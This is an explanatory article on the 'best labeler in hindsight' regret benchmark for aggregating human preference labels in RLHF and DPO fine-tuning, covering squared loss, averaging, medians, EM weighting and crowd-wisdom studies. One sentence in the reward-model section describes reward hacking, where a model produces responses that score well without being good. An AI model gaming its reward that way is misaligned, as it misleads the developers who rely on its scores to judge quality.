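# The Best Human Labeler in Hindsight as a Benchmark for Combining Preference Feedback

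## Preference labels from several people and how they are combined

The best human labeler in hindsight is a benchmark for rules that combine several people's judgments about a language model's answers. Developers ask people which of two responses is better and train the model on the replies. When several people judge the same pair, developers have to combine their replies into one training label. The benchmark compares a combining rule's total error over a long run of labeling with that of the person who proves most accurate once all the results are in. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, brought this comparison to language models from an older theory of forecasting. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, extended it to pools of mobile-phone users.

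### From a judgment to a changed model

To collect a preference label, developers have a model generate two responses to a prompt, A and B, and a person reads both and picks one. Training on such choices is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). For mathematics or code, a program can often check the answer, so no human choice is needed. But Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *HelpSteer3-Preference* that developers cannot verify this way whether a story is engaging, so they still depend on people for such tasks.

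There are two common routes from the choices to the model. On the older one, developers train a separate reward model, which gives every response a numerical score, r. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

probability that a person prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give 0.5, and a lead of about 0.85 for A gives 0.7. Developers fit the scores to make people's choices as likely as possible. They then fine-tune the language model to produce high-scoring responses, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a review, calls this method "fiddly" and lists failures including reward hacking, where the model finds responses that score well without being good.

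Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a reward model. The penalized objective has an exact solution, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) explains that, as a result, the difference between two rewards equals, up to a constant factor, the difference between two log-ratios, each comparing how probable the tuned model and the starting model make a response. Developers can therefore train on the pairs directly, raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. Hao and Duan build their setting on DPO. The question of how to combine several people's judgments arises with or without a reward model, because both methods start from labeled pairs.

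### What a label of 0.7 means

A probabilistic preference label is a number from 0 to 1 that gives the probability that the first of two responses, A, is better than the second, B. A label of 0.7 favors A with some doubt, 0.5 favors neither, and 0.3 favors B. This kind of label also shows how sure the person was, which a plain choice of A or B does not.

The extra information can change the training. If the label records only that A won, the DPO loss for that pair keeps falling as the model's preference for A grows, however extreme it gets. With a label of 0.7, one can weight the loss for "A won" by 70% and the loss for "B won" by 30%. This weighted loss is lowest when the model's implied preference for A is exactly 0.7. Hao and Duan's setting needs a step like this, because the DPO loss printed in both papers treats one response as the winner and has no term for the combined number.

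A label of 0.7 can also mean different things. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025), it is the fraction of annotators who voted for a response. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) uses a related idealization, in which the number is the share of a whole population and each person's label is a random draw from that population. In Hao and Duan's setting, a labeler has a private degree of belief about a result that nobody knows yet, as a forecaster does about tomorrow's rain, and submits a number to the system.

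An average of 0.7 for A can describe the share of people who choose A or a degree of belief in A. If seven people are certain of A and three are certain of B, the average is 0.7 even though nobody is in doubt. Ten people who each report a belief of 0.7 in A produce the same average. The benchmark needs at least the individual reports to be degrees of belief, because it scores each person's number against what later happened.

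Most existing datasets contain neither kind of number from the individual labeler. In HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, annotators chose among six grades running from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better". These grades measure how strongly an annotator prefers one response. An annotator can be quite certain that Response 1 is slightly better, so it isn't obvious what probability to assign to that answer.

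### How much people disagree

If everyone gave the same answer, one labeler per pair would be enough. How much people agree depends heavily on the task. *TaP* (2025), which presents a method for generating preference data automatically, had human annotators check 300 pairs by choosing A, B or a tie, and agreement between annotators was close to 80%. In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people judged which of two arguments was more persuasive, and two people agreed only 56.0% of the time, close to the 50% expected if they chose at random.

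Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets of mostly real user requests and kept every annotation. MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs with four annotators each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. They counted a pair as diverging when annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them saw more than a slight difference. 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs diverged. Annotators strongly preferred opposite responses in 11% of all MultiPref pairs and 15% of all HelpSteer2 pairs.

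They then read samples of the diverging pairs to find out why labelers disagreed, sometimes finding several causes for one pair. Differences over length and detail contributed in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases, and errors in the responses contributed in 14% and 24%. Many of the rest involved formatting, taste, or prompts with more than one reasonable interpretation. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the same distinction between label noise, where an annotator makes a mistake, and preference ambiguity, where different responses suit different users. More labelers help with noise because independent mistakes tend to cancel, but with ambiguity they may only give a better estimate of how people divide.

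Zhang and colleagues report that preference labels are usually combined by majority vote, which gives a pair that split annotators three to two the same label as a pair on which all five agreed. They found that reward models trained on such labels favored one response about as strongly on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed. Training on every individual annotation did not fix this.

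High agreement figures may describe the data after cleaning. For HelpSteer3-Preference, Wang and colleagues report a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.89, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Three to five annotators labeled each pair. The team kept the three who agreed most, and dropped the pair if even those three were far apart. The unfiltered annotations of HelpSteer2 have a kappa of 0.389. The two datasets differ in other ways, including stricter recruitment for the newer one, but the filtering surely accounts for much of the gap. The filtering is also a combining rule, since it gives an outlying annotator no weight on a pair purely because he differs from the others.

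People also don't always agree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated their comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 cases. When the original preference was slight, they did so in 17 of 29 cases. This sample is small, but a larger analysis also found inconsistency. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines pairs of similar prompts rated by the same person and counts scores at least 15 points apart as conflicting. The median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of these pairs in PRISM, a widely used preference dataset, and on about a third in the PluriHarms dataset. Some of these conflicts may be reasonable, since the prompts were similar but not identical. Still, a single person's labels seem unreliable, which is another reason to ask several people.

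It also matters who the labelers are. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) had 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India choose among responses written to reflect different values, and found that preferences varied widely within every country. The preference dataset released with the survey includes more than 2,500 sets of responses with at least ten annotators each, enough to show a division of opinion that three labelers could easily miss.

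### One slot of labeling

Hao and Duan study a repeated process in which a fixed pool of N labelers works over T time slots, each of which might last a week. Each slot proceeds as follows.

1. The current model generates two responses to each prompt in a batch, and every labeler submits a probability for every pair.
2. An aggregation scheme, meaning a rule that turns the pool's reports into one probabilistic label, combines the reports on each pair.
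3. The developer updates the model on the resulting labels, using DPO.
4. After the updated model is in use, the developer learns an outcome for each pair: 1 if the first response proved better, 0 if the second did.
5. The developer compares each labeler's reports with the outcomes and adjusts how much that labeler will count in the next slot.

Suppose three labelers report 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 on some pair. The uniform average adds the reports and divides by their number, which gives 0.6. The median takes the middle report, which is 0.8. The weighted average multiplies each report by the labeler's weight and divides the total by the sum of the weights. With weights of 1, 1 and 0.5, it gives 0.7.

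Those weights could result from earlier slots in which the third labeler did badly. Everyone starts with a weight of 1, so the weighted and uniform averages are equal in the first slot. If the outcome on this pair is 1, the third labeler's report was by far the worst, and a scheme that reweights by accuracy will lower his weight further relative to the others. The change doesn't affect the current slot, because its labels have already gone into the model.

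In the 2024 paper, Hao and Duan describe current practice as the first three steps with equal weights, and present the reweighting as their addition. Equal weighting simplifies what developers do, since majority votes and outlier filters are common. The 2026 paper instead represents current practice by a family of methods that estimate each labeler's reliability from the pattern of agreement among the reports, without using any outcomes.

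The fixed pool is a strong assumption. To compare a scheme with one person's total error over all T slots, that person must have reported in every slot, or there must be some way of filling in the missing reports. More than 6,400 people worked on HelpSteer3-Preference, but only three to five of them labeled each pair. Hao and Duan relax part of this requirement in the 2026 extension, with a version in which only one labeler reports per slot.

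The 2024 paper takes the outcome from the experience of customers who use the updated model, but doesn't explain how that experience settles which of two particular responses was better. The 2026 paper mostly avoids this difficulty through its choice of tasks. In one example, the prompt is whether a certain route is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 in the afternoon, and the two responses are yes and no. California's transport department records traffic with nearly 40,000 detectors in the road surface, and navigation companies receive the data only after a delay. The data therefore arrive too late to replace the labelers but can still be used to score them. It is much harder to say whether a preference between two stories or two pieces of advice has an outcome in this sense.

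### The origin in expert advice

Once outcomes exist, labeling is much like forecasting, and the benchmark comes from work on forecasting. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) uses weather prediction to explain the problem. Each morning, N experts state a probability that it will rain. A forecaster hears them all and then states his own. That evening, the forecaster and each expert take a loss equal to the distance between their stated probability and the result, which is 1 if it rained and 0 if it didn't. The losses add up over the days.

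The theory makes no assumptions about what produces the weather. It even allows an opponent who chooses what the experts say, waits for the forecaster's number, and then decides whether it rains. No method can guarantee better results than random guessing against such an opponent, so the goal is a total loss not much larger than the best expert's. If the weather is pure noise, the experts will mostly do badly too, and the forecaster's loss will not be much worse than theirs. If one expert has found a pattern, the forecaster has to notice quickly and follow that expert. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues proved that, with a suitable method, the excess over the best expert's loss grows no faster than roughly the square root of the number of days, so the excess per day shrinks toward zero.

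Hao and Duan replace the experts with labelers and the days with slots, each containing a batch of prompts instead of the original's single question. They call the excess over the best labeler regret. Making no assumptions about the data suits this setting well. The model that writes the responses changes after every slot, partly because of the labels it has just received, so treating the pairs as draws from one fixed source would be hard to defend. However, the benchmark scores each labeler on the pairs that actually came up. It does not account for how training on the best labeler's reports alone would have changed the model and therefore the later pairs.

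Hao and Duan's labelers want influence and may shade their reports to get it, whereas the experts in Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues' 1997 paper have no stake in how much the forecaster listens to them. Partly for that reason, the choice of loss matters more in Hao and Duan's setting. They use the squared distance between forecast and result, under which a labeler who believes the probability is 0.7 does best by reporting 0.7. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues used the plain distance, which would make 1 the best report for someone with the same belief.

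## The definition of the best labeler in hindsight

The regret of an aggregation scheme is its total loss minus the total loss of the pool's best labeler. Hao and Duan use the same formula in both papers. In lighter notation than theirs, it is

Regret = Σ_t (1/m_t) Σ_j (q_tj − y_tj)² − min_i Σ_t (1/m_t) Σ_j (b_itj − y_tj)²

Here t indexes the T slots and j indexes the m_t prompts in slot t. The outcome is y, the scheme's combined label is q, and b_i is labeler i's private belief, expressed as a probability.

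The first half is the squared difference between the combined label and the outcome on each prompt, averaged over the prompts in each slot and then summed over the slots. The second half is the smallest total when the same sum is computed for each labeler in the pool. The labeler with that total is the best labeler in hindsight.

A forecaster who assumes nothing about the outcomes has "no obvious baseline," as Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi explain in *Prediction, Learning, and Games*, a textbook on this theory. The formula therefore uses a member of the pool instead of a fixed standard of quality.

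Averaging inside each slot gives every slot equal weight, however many prompts it has. If one slot has 10 prompts and another has 1,000, a mistake in the small slot counts as much as 100 equally bad mistakes in the large one. This matters little when slots have about the same number of prompts.

### A pool of three labelers

Suppose three labelers judge four prompts, each prompt is a slot of its own, and everyone reports exactly what he believes.

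| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Total squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| Labeler A | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.23 |
| Labeler B | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| Labeler C | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.37 |
| Uniform average | 0.567 | 0.767 | 0.433 | 0.567 | 0.618 |

Labeler A loses 0.01, 0.04, 0.09 and 0.09, for a total of 0.23, the lowest in the pool. The uniform average loses 0.618, so its regret is 0.618 − 0.23 = 0.388. A person with no opinion who reported 0.5 every time would lose 0.25 per prompt and 1 in total, which is less than C lost.

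The formula adds up each labeler's losses over all the slots before it takes the minimum, so it compares the scheme with the same labeler in every slot. C was closest on prompt 2. A comparison that could change labelers between slots would use C's report there and A's on the other three prompts, for a total loss of 0.20, which is harder to match than 0.23.

The formula can also be applied only after all the outcomes are known. The reports alone don't determine that A is best. If the outcomes had been 0, 1, 1, 0, the same reports would have made C the best labeler, with a loss of 0.37, and A the worst, with a loss of 1.83.

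Choosing in hindsight also rewards luck, so the best labeler in hindsight may not be the most skilled one, especially in a short run. Suppose 100 labelers know nothing, and each flips a coin on every prompt to decide whether to report 0 or 1. Over four prompts, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one of them gets everything right. If one does, the benchmark is a loss of zero, which a scheme could match only by luck. Over 1,000 prompts, the luckiest of the 100 would be right only about 54% of the time.

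The scheme's loss depends on reports, but the formula scores the best labeler on his beliefs. Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, likewise define the best expert as the one with the lowest true loss, which depends on his beliefs rather than his reports. If the best labeler were scored on his reports, a scheme could lose everything the pool knew and still have zero regret. For example, if it led every labeler to report 0.5 regardless of what he knew, its labels would all be 0.5 too, so its loss would equal that of every labeler's reports. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, call regret measured against beliefs strategic regret and note that it can be higher or lower than ordinary regret. A developer can't observe beliefs, so he can compute strategic regret only if the labelers report honestly,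 in which case it equals ordinary regret.

### Being right and having a low loss

Hao and Duan score the scheme and the labelers by the same squared loss. This loss also defines a labeler's accuracy, so a different loss can make a different labeler the best.

In the table, A, B and the uniform average all favored the better response on all four prompts. If one counted only mistakes, all three would be perfect, and the average would have no regret. But B's squared loss is almost three times A's, because he never gives the better response more than 0.6.

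The two measures can rank labelers in opposite orders. Suppose a cautious labeler always assigns 0.6 to the better response. He is never wrong, but he loses 0.4² = 0.16 on every prompt. A bold labeler assigns 0.95 to the response he favors and is right nine times in ten. He loses 0.0025 when he is right and 0.9025 when he is wrong, which averages 0.0925. The bold labeler is therefore better under the squared loss, and would be at any accuracy above 82.5%.

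Whether this ranking is sensible depends on how the developer uses the labels. For a developer who only wants to know which response won, the cautious labeler is better. But if the developer trains on the number, with the weighted loss described earlier, a label of 0.6 pulls the model toward only a 60% preference for a response that always proves better. The squared loss penalizes this lack of confidence, which matters for training.

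A developer who noticed the pattern could get perfect labels by replacing every 0.6 from the cautious labeler with a 1, but the benchmark uses each labeler's original numbers.

Real forecasters show similar patterns. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, compared 85 rain forecasts with how often it then rained. The stated probabilities were related to the observed frequencies, but Brier concluded that the forecaster should adjust his scale.

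### Why the squared loss suits probabilities

Suppose a labeler believes that the first response is better with probability b, and he reports p. He expects to lose (1 − p)² with probability b and p² with probability 1 − b. Multiplying this out gives

expected squared loss = (p − b)² + b(1 − b)

The second term is the same whatever he reports. The first is zero when p equals b and positive otherwise, so he does best by reporting his belief. If b is 0.7, he expects to lose 0.21 by reporting 0.7, 0.25 by reporting 0.5, and 0.30 by reporting 1. A loss is called proper if nobody can lower his expected loss by reporting something other than his belief. Under the squared loss, every other report is strictly worse, which is a slightly stronger condition.

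The same equation accounts for the losses of the cautious and bold labelers, if b now stands for how often the favored response really is better. For the cautious labeler, b is 1 and p is 0.6, so his whole loss of 0.16 comes from the gap between p and b. For the bold labeler, b is 0.9 and p is 0.95. The gap adds only 0.0025 to his loss, which he could remove by reporting 0.9. The other 0.09 comes from his not knowing which of his judgments are wrong.

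Brier worked at the United States Weather Bureau, and he proposed the squared score to give forecasters no reason to predict anything other than what they expected. Under many scoring systems they could do well by doing so, because it is often easier to work out which forecast will score well than to analyze the weather. He wrote that a forecaster who puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself".

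Brier's score adds the squared error for rain to the squared error for no rain, so it runs from 0 to 2 and is exactly twice the loss in Hao and Duan's formula. In Brier's example of ten forecasts, it rained three times and the forecaster scored 0.19. A forecaster who couldn't tell the days apart would have done best by saying 0.3 every day, for a score of 0.42. Saying 0.2 every day would have scored 0.44.

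Labelers have a similar fallback. If the developer puts each pair of responses in random order, the first will be better about half the time, so a labeler who can't tell them apart does best by reporting 0.5. Halving Brier's score for that report gives a loss of 0.25 per prompt, and C did worse than that.

The absolute loss, which is the plain distance between the report and the outcome, works differently. With the same b and p,

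expected absolute loss = b(1 − p) + (1 − b)p = b + p(1 − 2b)

This is linear in p, so it is lowest at p = 1 if b is above 0.5 and at p = 0 if b is below 0.5. A labeler who believes 0.7 expects to lose 0.42 by reporting 0.7 and 0.30 by reporting 1.

Roughgarden and Schrijvers give an example of how this can spoil a combined forecast. One expert believes that an event has probability 0.49, and another is certain that it will happen. Their beliefs average 0.745, which favors the event. But if both want to keep their weights high under the absolute loss, the first expert reports 0 and the second reports 1. With equal weights, their reports average 0.5, which is a tie.

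The absolute loss still makes sense for problems where the forecaster eventually has to pick a side. If a forecaster turns a probability of 0.7 into a choice by picking the first response at random 70% of the time, the probability of a mistake equals the absolute loss. In an early version of their work from 1995, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues measured performance this way, by comparing expected numbers of mistakes.

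The absolute loss makes less sense when the developer keeps the probability as a label. If the response that looks better really is better on 70% of prompts, a labeler who always gives that response a probability of 1 has an average absolute loss of 0.30 per prompt, while one who always gives it 0.7 has an average loss of 0.42. The benchmark would therefore favor the overconfident labeler even if both were honest. Under the squared loss, the overconfident labeler's average is still 0.30, but the other's is only 0.21.

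If the loss is proper, a labeler who wants a low expected loss does best by reporting honestly. Hao and Duan's labelers have a somewhat different aim, which is to gain influence over the labels.

### Vanishing regret

Regret is a total, so a regret of 20 means little without the number of slots, T. A scheme has vanishing regret if, over a long run, its regret grows more slowly than T, so that the regret per slot tends to zero or below.

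If the four prompts in the table kept repeating with the same reports, the uniform average would add 0.388 to its regret in every round of four, so its regret per slot would stay at 0.097. Suppose another scheme's regret after T slots is 2√T. After 100 slots its regret is 20, or 0.2 per slot, which is about twice that of the uniform average. After 10,000 slots its regret is 200, but only 0.02 per slot.

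This example also shows a weakness of the definition. Vanishing regret describes what happens in the limit, but with weekly slots, 100 slots take almost two years and 10,000 take nearly two centuries. A developer also needs to know how large the regret can be over the number of slots he will run.

A scheme has vanishing regret only if its regret vanishes for every possible sequence of beliefs and outcomes. Low regret in a single run isn't enough, because that run may have been easy. In the table, for instance, the uniform average would have had no regret if the three labelers had agreed on every prompt.

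Regret measures only the quality of the resulting labels, so a scheme can achieve vanishing regret without discovering who the best labeler is. Hao and Duan describe the aim of their 2026 paper as identifying the most accurate worker and giving him the largest weight. But if two labelers are almost equally accurate, a scheme can split the weight between them indefinitely and add very little regret.

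### Negative regret

A scheme can have a lower loss than the best labeler. Suppose a run has two prompts and both outcomes are 1. One labeler reports 0.9 and then 0.5, and the other reports 0.5 and then 0.9. Each has a loss of 0.01 + 0.25 = 0.26. Averaging their reports gives 0.7 both times, for a loss of 0.18 and a regret of −0.08. The average does better because each labeler is unsure where the other is confident.

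The 2026 paper calls committing to the best worker the "ideal choice" for the platform. That is true among single workers, but the example shows that a mixture can be better. The example also shows a small flaw in the formal definition in both papers, which requires regret divided by T to tend to exactly zero. If these two prompts repeated forever, the average would have a regret of −0.04 per slot, so it would fail the definition despite outperforming the best worker. Requiring a limit of zero or below would be more sensible.

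A scheme can also lose less than the best labeler by switching between labelers. In the table, a scheme that happened to follow C on prompt 2 and A otherwise would lose 0.20, for a regret of −0.03. Switching is the only way to get negative regret in Hao and Duan's version with one report per slot. In that version, the developer picks a labeler at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and uses that labeler's report as the label. The formula then sets the scheme's loss to the average of the labelers' own losses, weighted by those chances. With equal chances throughout, the table gives a loss of 0.747, compared with 0.618 for the averaged label. The benchmark is still 0.23, so the regret rises to 0.517.

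How far can a scheme get ahead in this way? Guzmán, Mehta and Mortazavi (2021), in *Best-Case Lower Bounds in Online Learning*, studied the question for losses of this averaged kind. One of the rules they examined is Hedge, a standard method that lowers an expert's weight exponentially as his losses add up. If the learning rate, which plays the part of the step size, stays fixed, the regret of Hedge is never negative. If it falls in proportion to one over the square root of the slot number, they show that

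−½ √(T ln N) ≤ regret ≤ √(T ln N)

With 50 labelers and 100 slots, the regret lies between about −9.9 and 19.8. Both limits grow more slowly than T, so over a long run the rule's average performance per slot stays close to the best labeler's. Guzmán and colleagues point out that methods built to follow changes in who is best can do much better than any single expert. Such methods help, for example, when one labeler is reliable in the first half of the run and another in the second.

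Their limits don't apply to the squared loss of an averaged label. In the example with two labelers, the average with fixed weights gains 0.04 per slot for as long as the pattern continues.

### When the whole pool is poor

Regret compares a scheme with the best labeler in its pool, so it can be low even when the labels are bad. Suppose all the labelers overrate confident, well-presented answers. They always give such an answer 0.9, but it is better only half the time. Each labeler loses 0.01 on half the prompts and 0.81 on the other half, or 0.41 on average. Every weighted average of their reports also loses 0.41, so it has zero regret. Ignoring the labelers and always using 0.5 would lose only 0.25.

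A developer can guard against this failure by adding an artificial labeler who always reports 0.5. The best labeler in the enlarged pool then loses at most 0.25 per prompt on average, so a scheme with vanishing regret can't do worse than that in the long run. This protects the developer from labels that are worse than no opinion, but it can't supply knowledge that nobody in the pool has.

A scheme with substantial regret may also produce good labels. If the best labeler loses 0.01 per prompt and the scheme loses 0.05, its regret stays at 0.04 per prompt. Its labels are still far more accurate than those from the pool that lost 0.41 with no regret.

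## When averages, medians and majority agreement miss the target, and when averaging beats it

Uniform averaging, the median and weighting by agreement all fail to achieve vanishing regret. For each method, Hao and Duan describe a run in which one labeler is always right, most of the others are wrong, and the regret grows in proportion to T. But an average can also beat every labeler in the pool. Whether it does depends on how much the labelers differ in accuracy and how much their reports differ from one another.

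### One good labeler in a bad pool

In Hao and Duan's proof for the uniform average, one labeler always assigns probability 1 to the response that proves better, so the best labeler's total loss is zero. The others do badly enough to keep the average far from the outcome. Suppose four of five labelers are always certain of the wrong response. When the outcome is 1, the reports are 1, 0, 0, 0 and 0, so their average is 0.2 and its loss is 0.8² = 0.64. When the outcome is 0, the average is 0.8 and the loss is again 0.64. The regret is therefore 64 after 100 slots and 6,400 after 10,000. The uniform average gives the good labeler a fifth of the weight in every slot, however accurate he has been.

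One such run is enough to settle the matter, because vanishing regret has to hold for every possible run.

The proof has a small gap. Hao and Duan assume that the average loses at least 1/2 on every prompt, but their model allows as few as two labelers. If all but one of N labelers are completely wrong, the average loses ((N − 1)/N)². That is 1/4 for two labelers, 4/9 for three and 9/16 for four, so the assumption requires at least four. The conclusion still holds, because with three labelers the regret is 4T/9, which also grows in proportion to T.

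The notation is also misleading. Both papers give the regret as O(T), which means it grows no faster than some multiple of T. Every scheme satisfies this, including very good ones, because the squared loss on a prompt is never more than 1. Showing that averaging fails requires a lower bound, usually written Ω(T), which means the regret is at least some positive multiple of T. The example does provide that bound. Hao and Duan's description of the result in words, as a regret per slot that doesn't vanish, is correct.

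The regret can grow in proportion to T even without four people who are always certain and always wrong, which is hard to imagine. Suppose the other four can't tell the responses apart and honestly report 0.5. The average is then 0.6 when the outcome is 1 and 0.4 when it is 0, so it loses 0.16 per prompt while the best labeler still loses nothing. Something like this could easily happen with medical or legal prompts if only one labeler has the relevant training.

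### The median

The median doesn't depend on how far the extreme reports are from the middle one. This protects it from a few bad labelers, but not from a bad majority. The table shows what happens in a pool of five when some labelers are certain and wrong and the rest are certain and right.

| Wrong labelers | Loss of the uniform average | Loss of the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0 |
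| 3 | 0.36 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 1 |

In every row, at least one labeler is perfect, so each loss is also the regret per prompt. With one or two wrong labelers, the median is better than the average. With three or four, it is much worse, because it gives the correct minority no influence.

In 2024, Hao and Duan argued that the median also gives labelers an incentive to misreport. In their 2026 paper, they show that the median's regret can grow in proportion to T even if every labeler is honest. Their example again has one perfect labeler, and the median loses at least 1/2 per prompt. Three labelers are enough if the other two are wrong.

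When the number of labelers is even, Hao and Duan take the lower of the two middle reports as the median, instead of following the usual convention of averaging them. Suppose four labelers give response A probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9. The label for A is then 0.4. If the developer had shown the responses in the opposite order, the same people would have given B probabilities of 0.8, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. The lower middle report would then be 0.2 for B, which is 0.8 for A, so the order of presentation would decide which response the label favors. Averaging the two middle reports gives 0.6 for A in both cases.

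### Weighting by agreement

A developer without outcomes can still try to work out who is reliable by looking at who agrees with whom. Dawid and Skene published the classic method for this in 1979. It treats the outcomes as unknown and finds them together with the labelers' reliability, using a procedure called expectation-maximization (EM). In its simplest form, each labeler picks a response, and the calculation alternates between two steps:

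1. From the current estimates of how often each labeler is right, calculate the probability that each response is the better one.
2. From those probabilities, estimate again how often each labeler is right.

In the pool with one perfect labeler and four who are always wrong, every prompt gets four votes for the wrong response and one for the right one. If every labeler's reliability is initially set to 70%, the odds in favor of the wrong response are (0.7/0.3)³, or 12.7 to 1, which gives it a 0.93 probability of being correct. The second step then raises the estimated reliability of the four to 0.93 and lowers that of the perfect labeler to 0.07. Because his estimate is now below 0.5, his choices count as evidence for the opposite response in the next round, and the odds in favor of the wrong response rise above 300,000 to 1.

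The resulting labels lose almost exactly 1 per prompt, which Hao and Duan idealize as a regret of T, the largest possible. They claim only that EM can produce this result, depending on the data and its starting point. In this simple version, though, it happens whenever EM starts by assigning every labeler the same reliability above one half.

If the method had started by assuming that each labeler was right 30% of the time, the same reports would have led it to the right answer on every prompt. Four reliable labelers and one hopeless one produce the same pattern of agreement as four hopeless labelers and one reliable one, so the method has to rely on its starting assumption that most labelers are usually right.

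Lee and Lee (2017), in *The relationship between crowd majority and accuracy for binary decisions*, examined two-way choices in nine domains and found that the relationship between the size of a majority and its accuracy took many different forms. A developer therefore can't assume that an 80% majority is as trustworthy on one kind of prompt as on another.

A shared bias is especially hard to detect from agreement. In *How to outsmart a crowd of 5000 people in 4 minutes*, Stafford describes a crowd whose average guess for the height of the Eiffel Tower was 344.4 meters, close to the true 324. The same crowd's average guess for the number of Roman emperors was 19.5, when there were 134. Stafford suspects people relied on their memory of the famous ones. He also thinks someone in the crowd must have been close to the right answer, but averaging hid that person's guess. Similarly, if most labelers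 overrate long answers, the few who don't will look unreliable.

### The value of seeing outcomes

These failures are not peculiar to the three rules. No rule that ignores outcomes can have vanishing regret, however cleverly it uses the reports.

Suppose one labeler always reports 1 and everyone else always reports 0. In one run, every outcome is 1 and the lone labeler is perfect, while in a second run, every outcome is 0 and the others are perfect. The reports are identical, so a rule that doesn't use outcomes must produce the same label, q, on a given prompt in both runs. It loses (1 − q)² in the first run and q² in the second, which add up to at least 1/2. Over T slots, the rule therefore loses at least T/4 in one of the runs, while the best labeler loses nothing in either.

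Hao and Duan compare their scheme, which receives an outcome for every prompt after each slot, with the average, the median and EM, which receive none. Part of any gap in regret therefore comes from that extra information. The comparison is still useful for the traffic questions in the 2026 paper, because the developer gets the sensor data anyway and has good reason to use it. A developer who never learns any outcomes couldn't run Hao and Duan's scheme.

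### Why an average can beat everyone in it

The case for averaging rests on a short piece of algebra. Let p_i be labeler i's report on some prompt, p̄ the average report and y the outcome. Each labeler's error can be split into two parts:

p_i − y = (p_i − p̄) + (p̄ − y)

Square both sides and average over the labelers. The cross term is 2(p̄ − y) times the average of p_i − p̄, which is zero because the reports lie above and below their own average by equal amounts in total. This leaves

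loss of the average = mean loss of the labelers − spread of the reports

where the spread is the mean squared distance of the reports from their average. Krogh and Vedelsby used this identity in 1995 to explain why it helps to combine neural networks that disagree. It also holds for weighted averages if one uses the same weights in all three terms.

The spread can't be negative, so the average is never worse than the mean labeler, and it is strictly better whenever any two reports differ. But the benchmark is the best labeler, not the mean one. Subtracting his loss from both sides gives the regret per prompt over a run:

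regret of the average = (mean loss − best labeler's loss) − mean spread

The average therefore beats the best labeler when the spread of the reports exceeds the gap between the pool's mean loss and the best labeler's loss. In the pool with four wrong labelers, the mean loss is 0.8 and the spread is only 0.16, so the regret is again 0.64.

The condition holds for the two labelers described earlier, who took turns reporting 0.9 and 0.5 when the outcome was always 1. Neither had an advantage over the mean, so the regret of −0.04 per prompt was minus the spread. If they alternate between 1.0 and 0.4 instead, each loses 0.18 per prompt on average, while their average report loses 0.09. The spread rises to 0.3² = 0.09 and the regret falls to −0.09 per prompt, so over T prompts the best labeler's total loss exceeds that of the average report by 0.09T.

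This gain depends on the squared loss. Probability reports can't fall on opposite sides of an outcome that is either 0 or 1, so their errors don't cancel as a high and a low estimate of a temperature can. Under absolute loss, the average report therefore has exactly the same loss as the labelers have on average, and it can never beat the best labeler. Squared loss penalizes one error of 0.6 more heavily than two errors of 0.3, so averaging helps by turning large errors into moderate ones.

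Probability reports can still fall on either side of the true frequency. Suppose that on pairs of a certain kind, the first response proves better 70% of the time. One labeler reports 0.5 and another 0.9. Each has an expected loss of 0.25, of which 0.21 is unavoidable and 0.04 comes from being 0.2 away from the true frequency. Their average is 0.7, which has an expected loss of only 0.21.

### Human crowds and their best members

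*The wisdom of select crowds* (2014) bears on how often real groups meet this condition. Its abstract reports that the average opinion often beats the person whom the group perceives as most knowledgeable. *The Wisdom of Small Crowds* (Mannes, Soll and Larrick, 2012), an earlier manuscript of that work, tested averages against members with the best past records.

They used 40 datasets from laboratory studies, with about 31,700 estimates of things like distances, prices and weights from nearly 1,400 people. They also used about 28,000 forecasts of six American economic indicators, made by professional economists between 1969 and 2009. For each question, they compared the average of all the answers with the answer of the person who had been most accurate, either on the previous question or over all earlier questions. They also averaged the answers of the two to ten people with the best records.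 The table shows how much smaller each method's error was than the average individual's.

| Method | Laboratory estimates | Economic forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Average of everyone | 37% | 21% |
| Best person on the previous question | 12% | 15% |
| Best person on the longer record | 25% | 10% |
| Small group chosen on the longer record | 42% | 24% |

The average of everyone's answers beat the person who did best on the previous question in 35 of the 40 laboratory datasets and on five of the six economic indicators. It beat the person with the best record over a longer run of questions in 27 datasets and on all six indicators.

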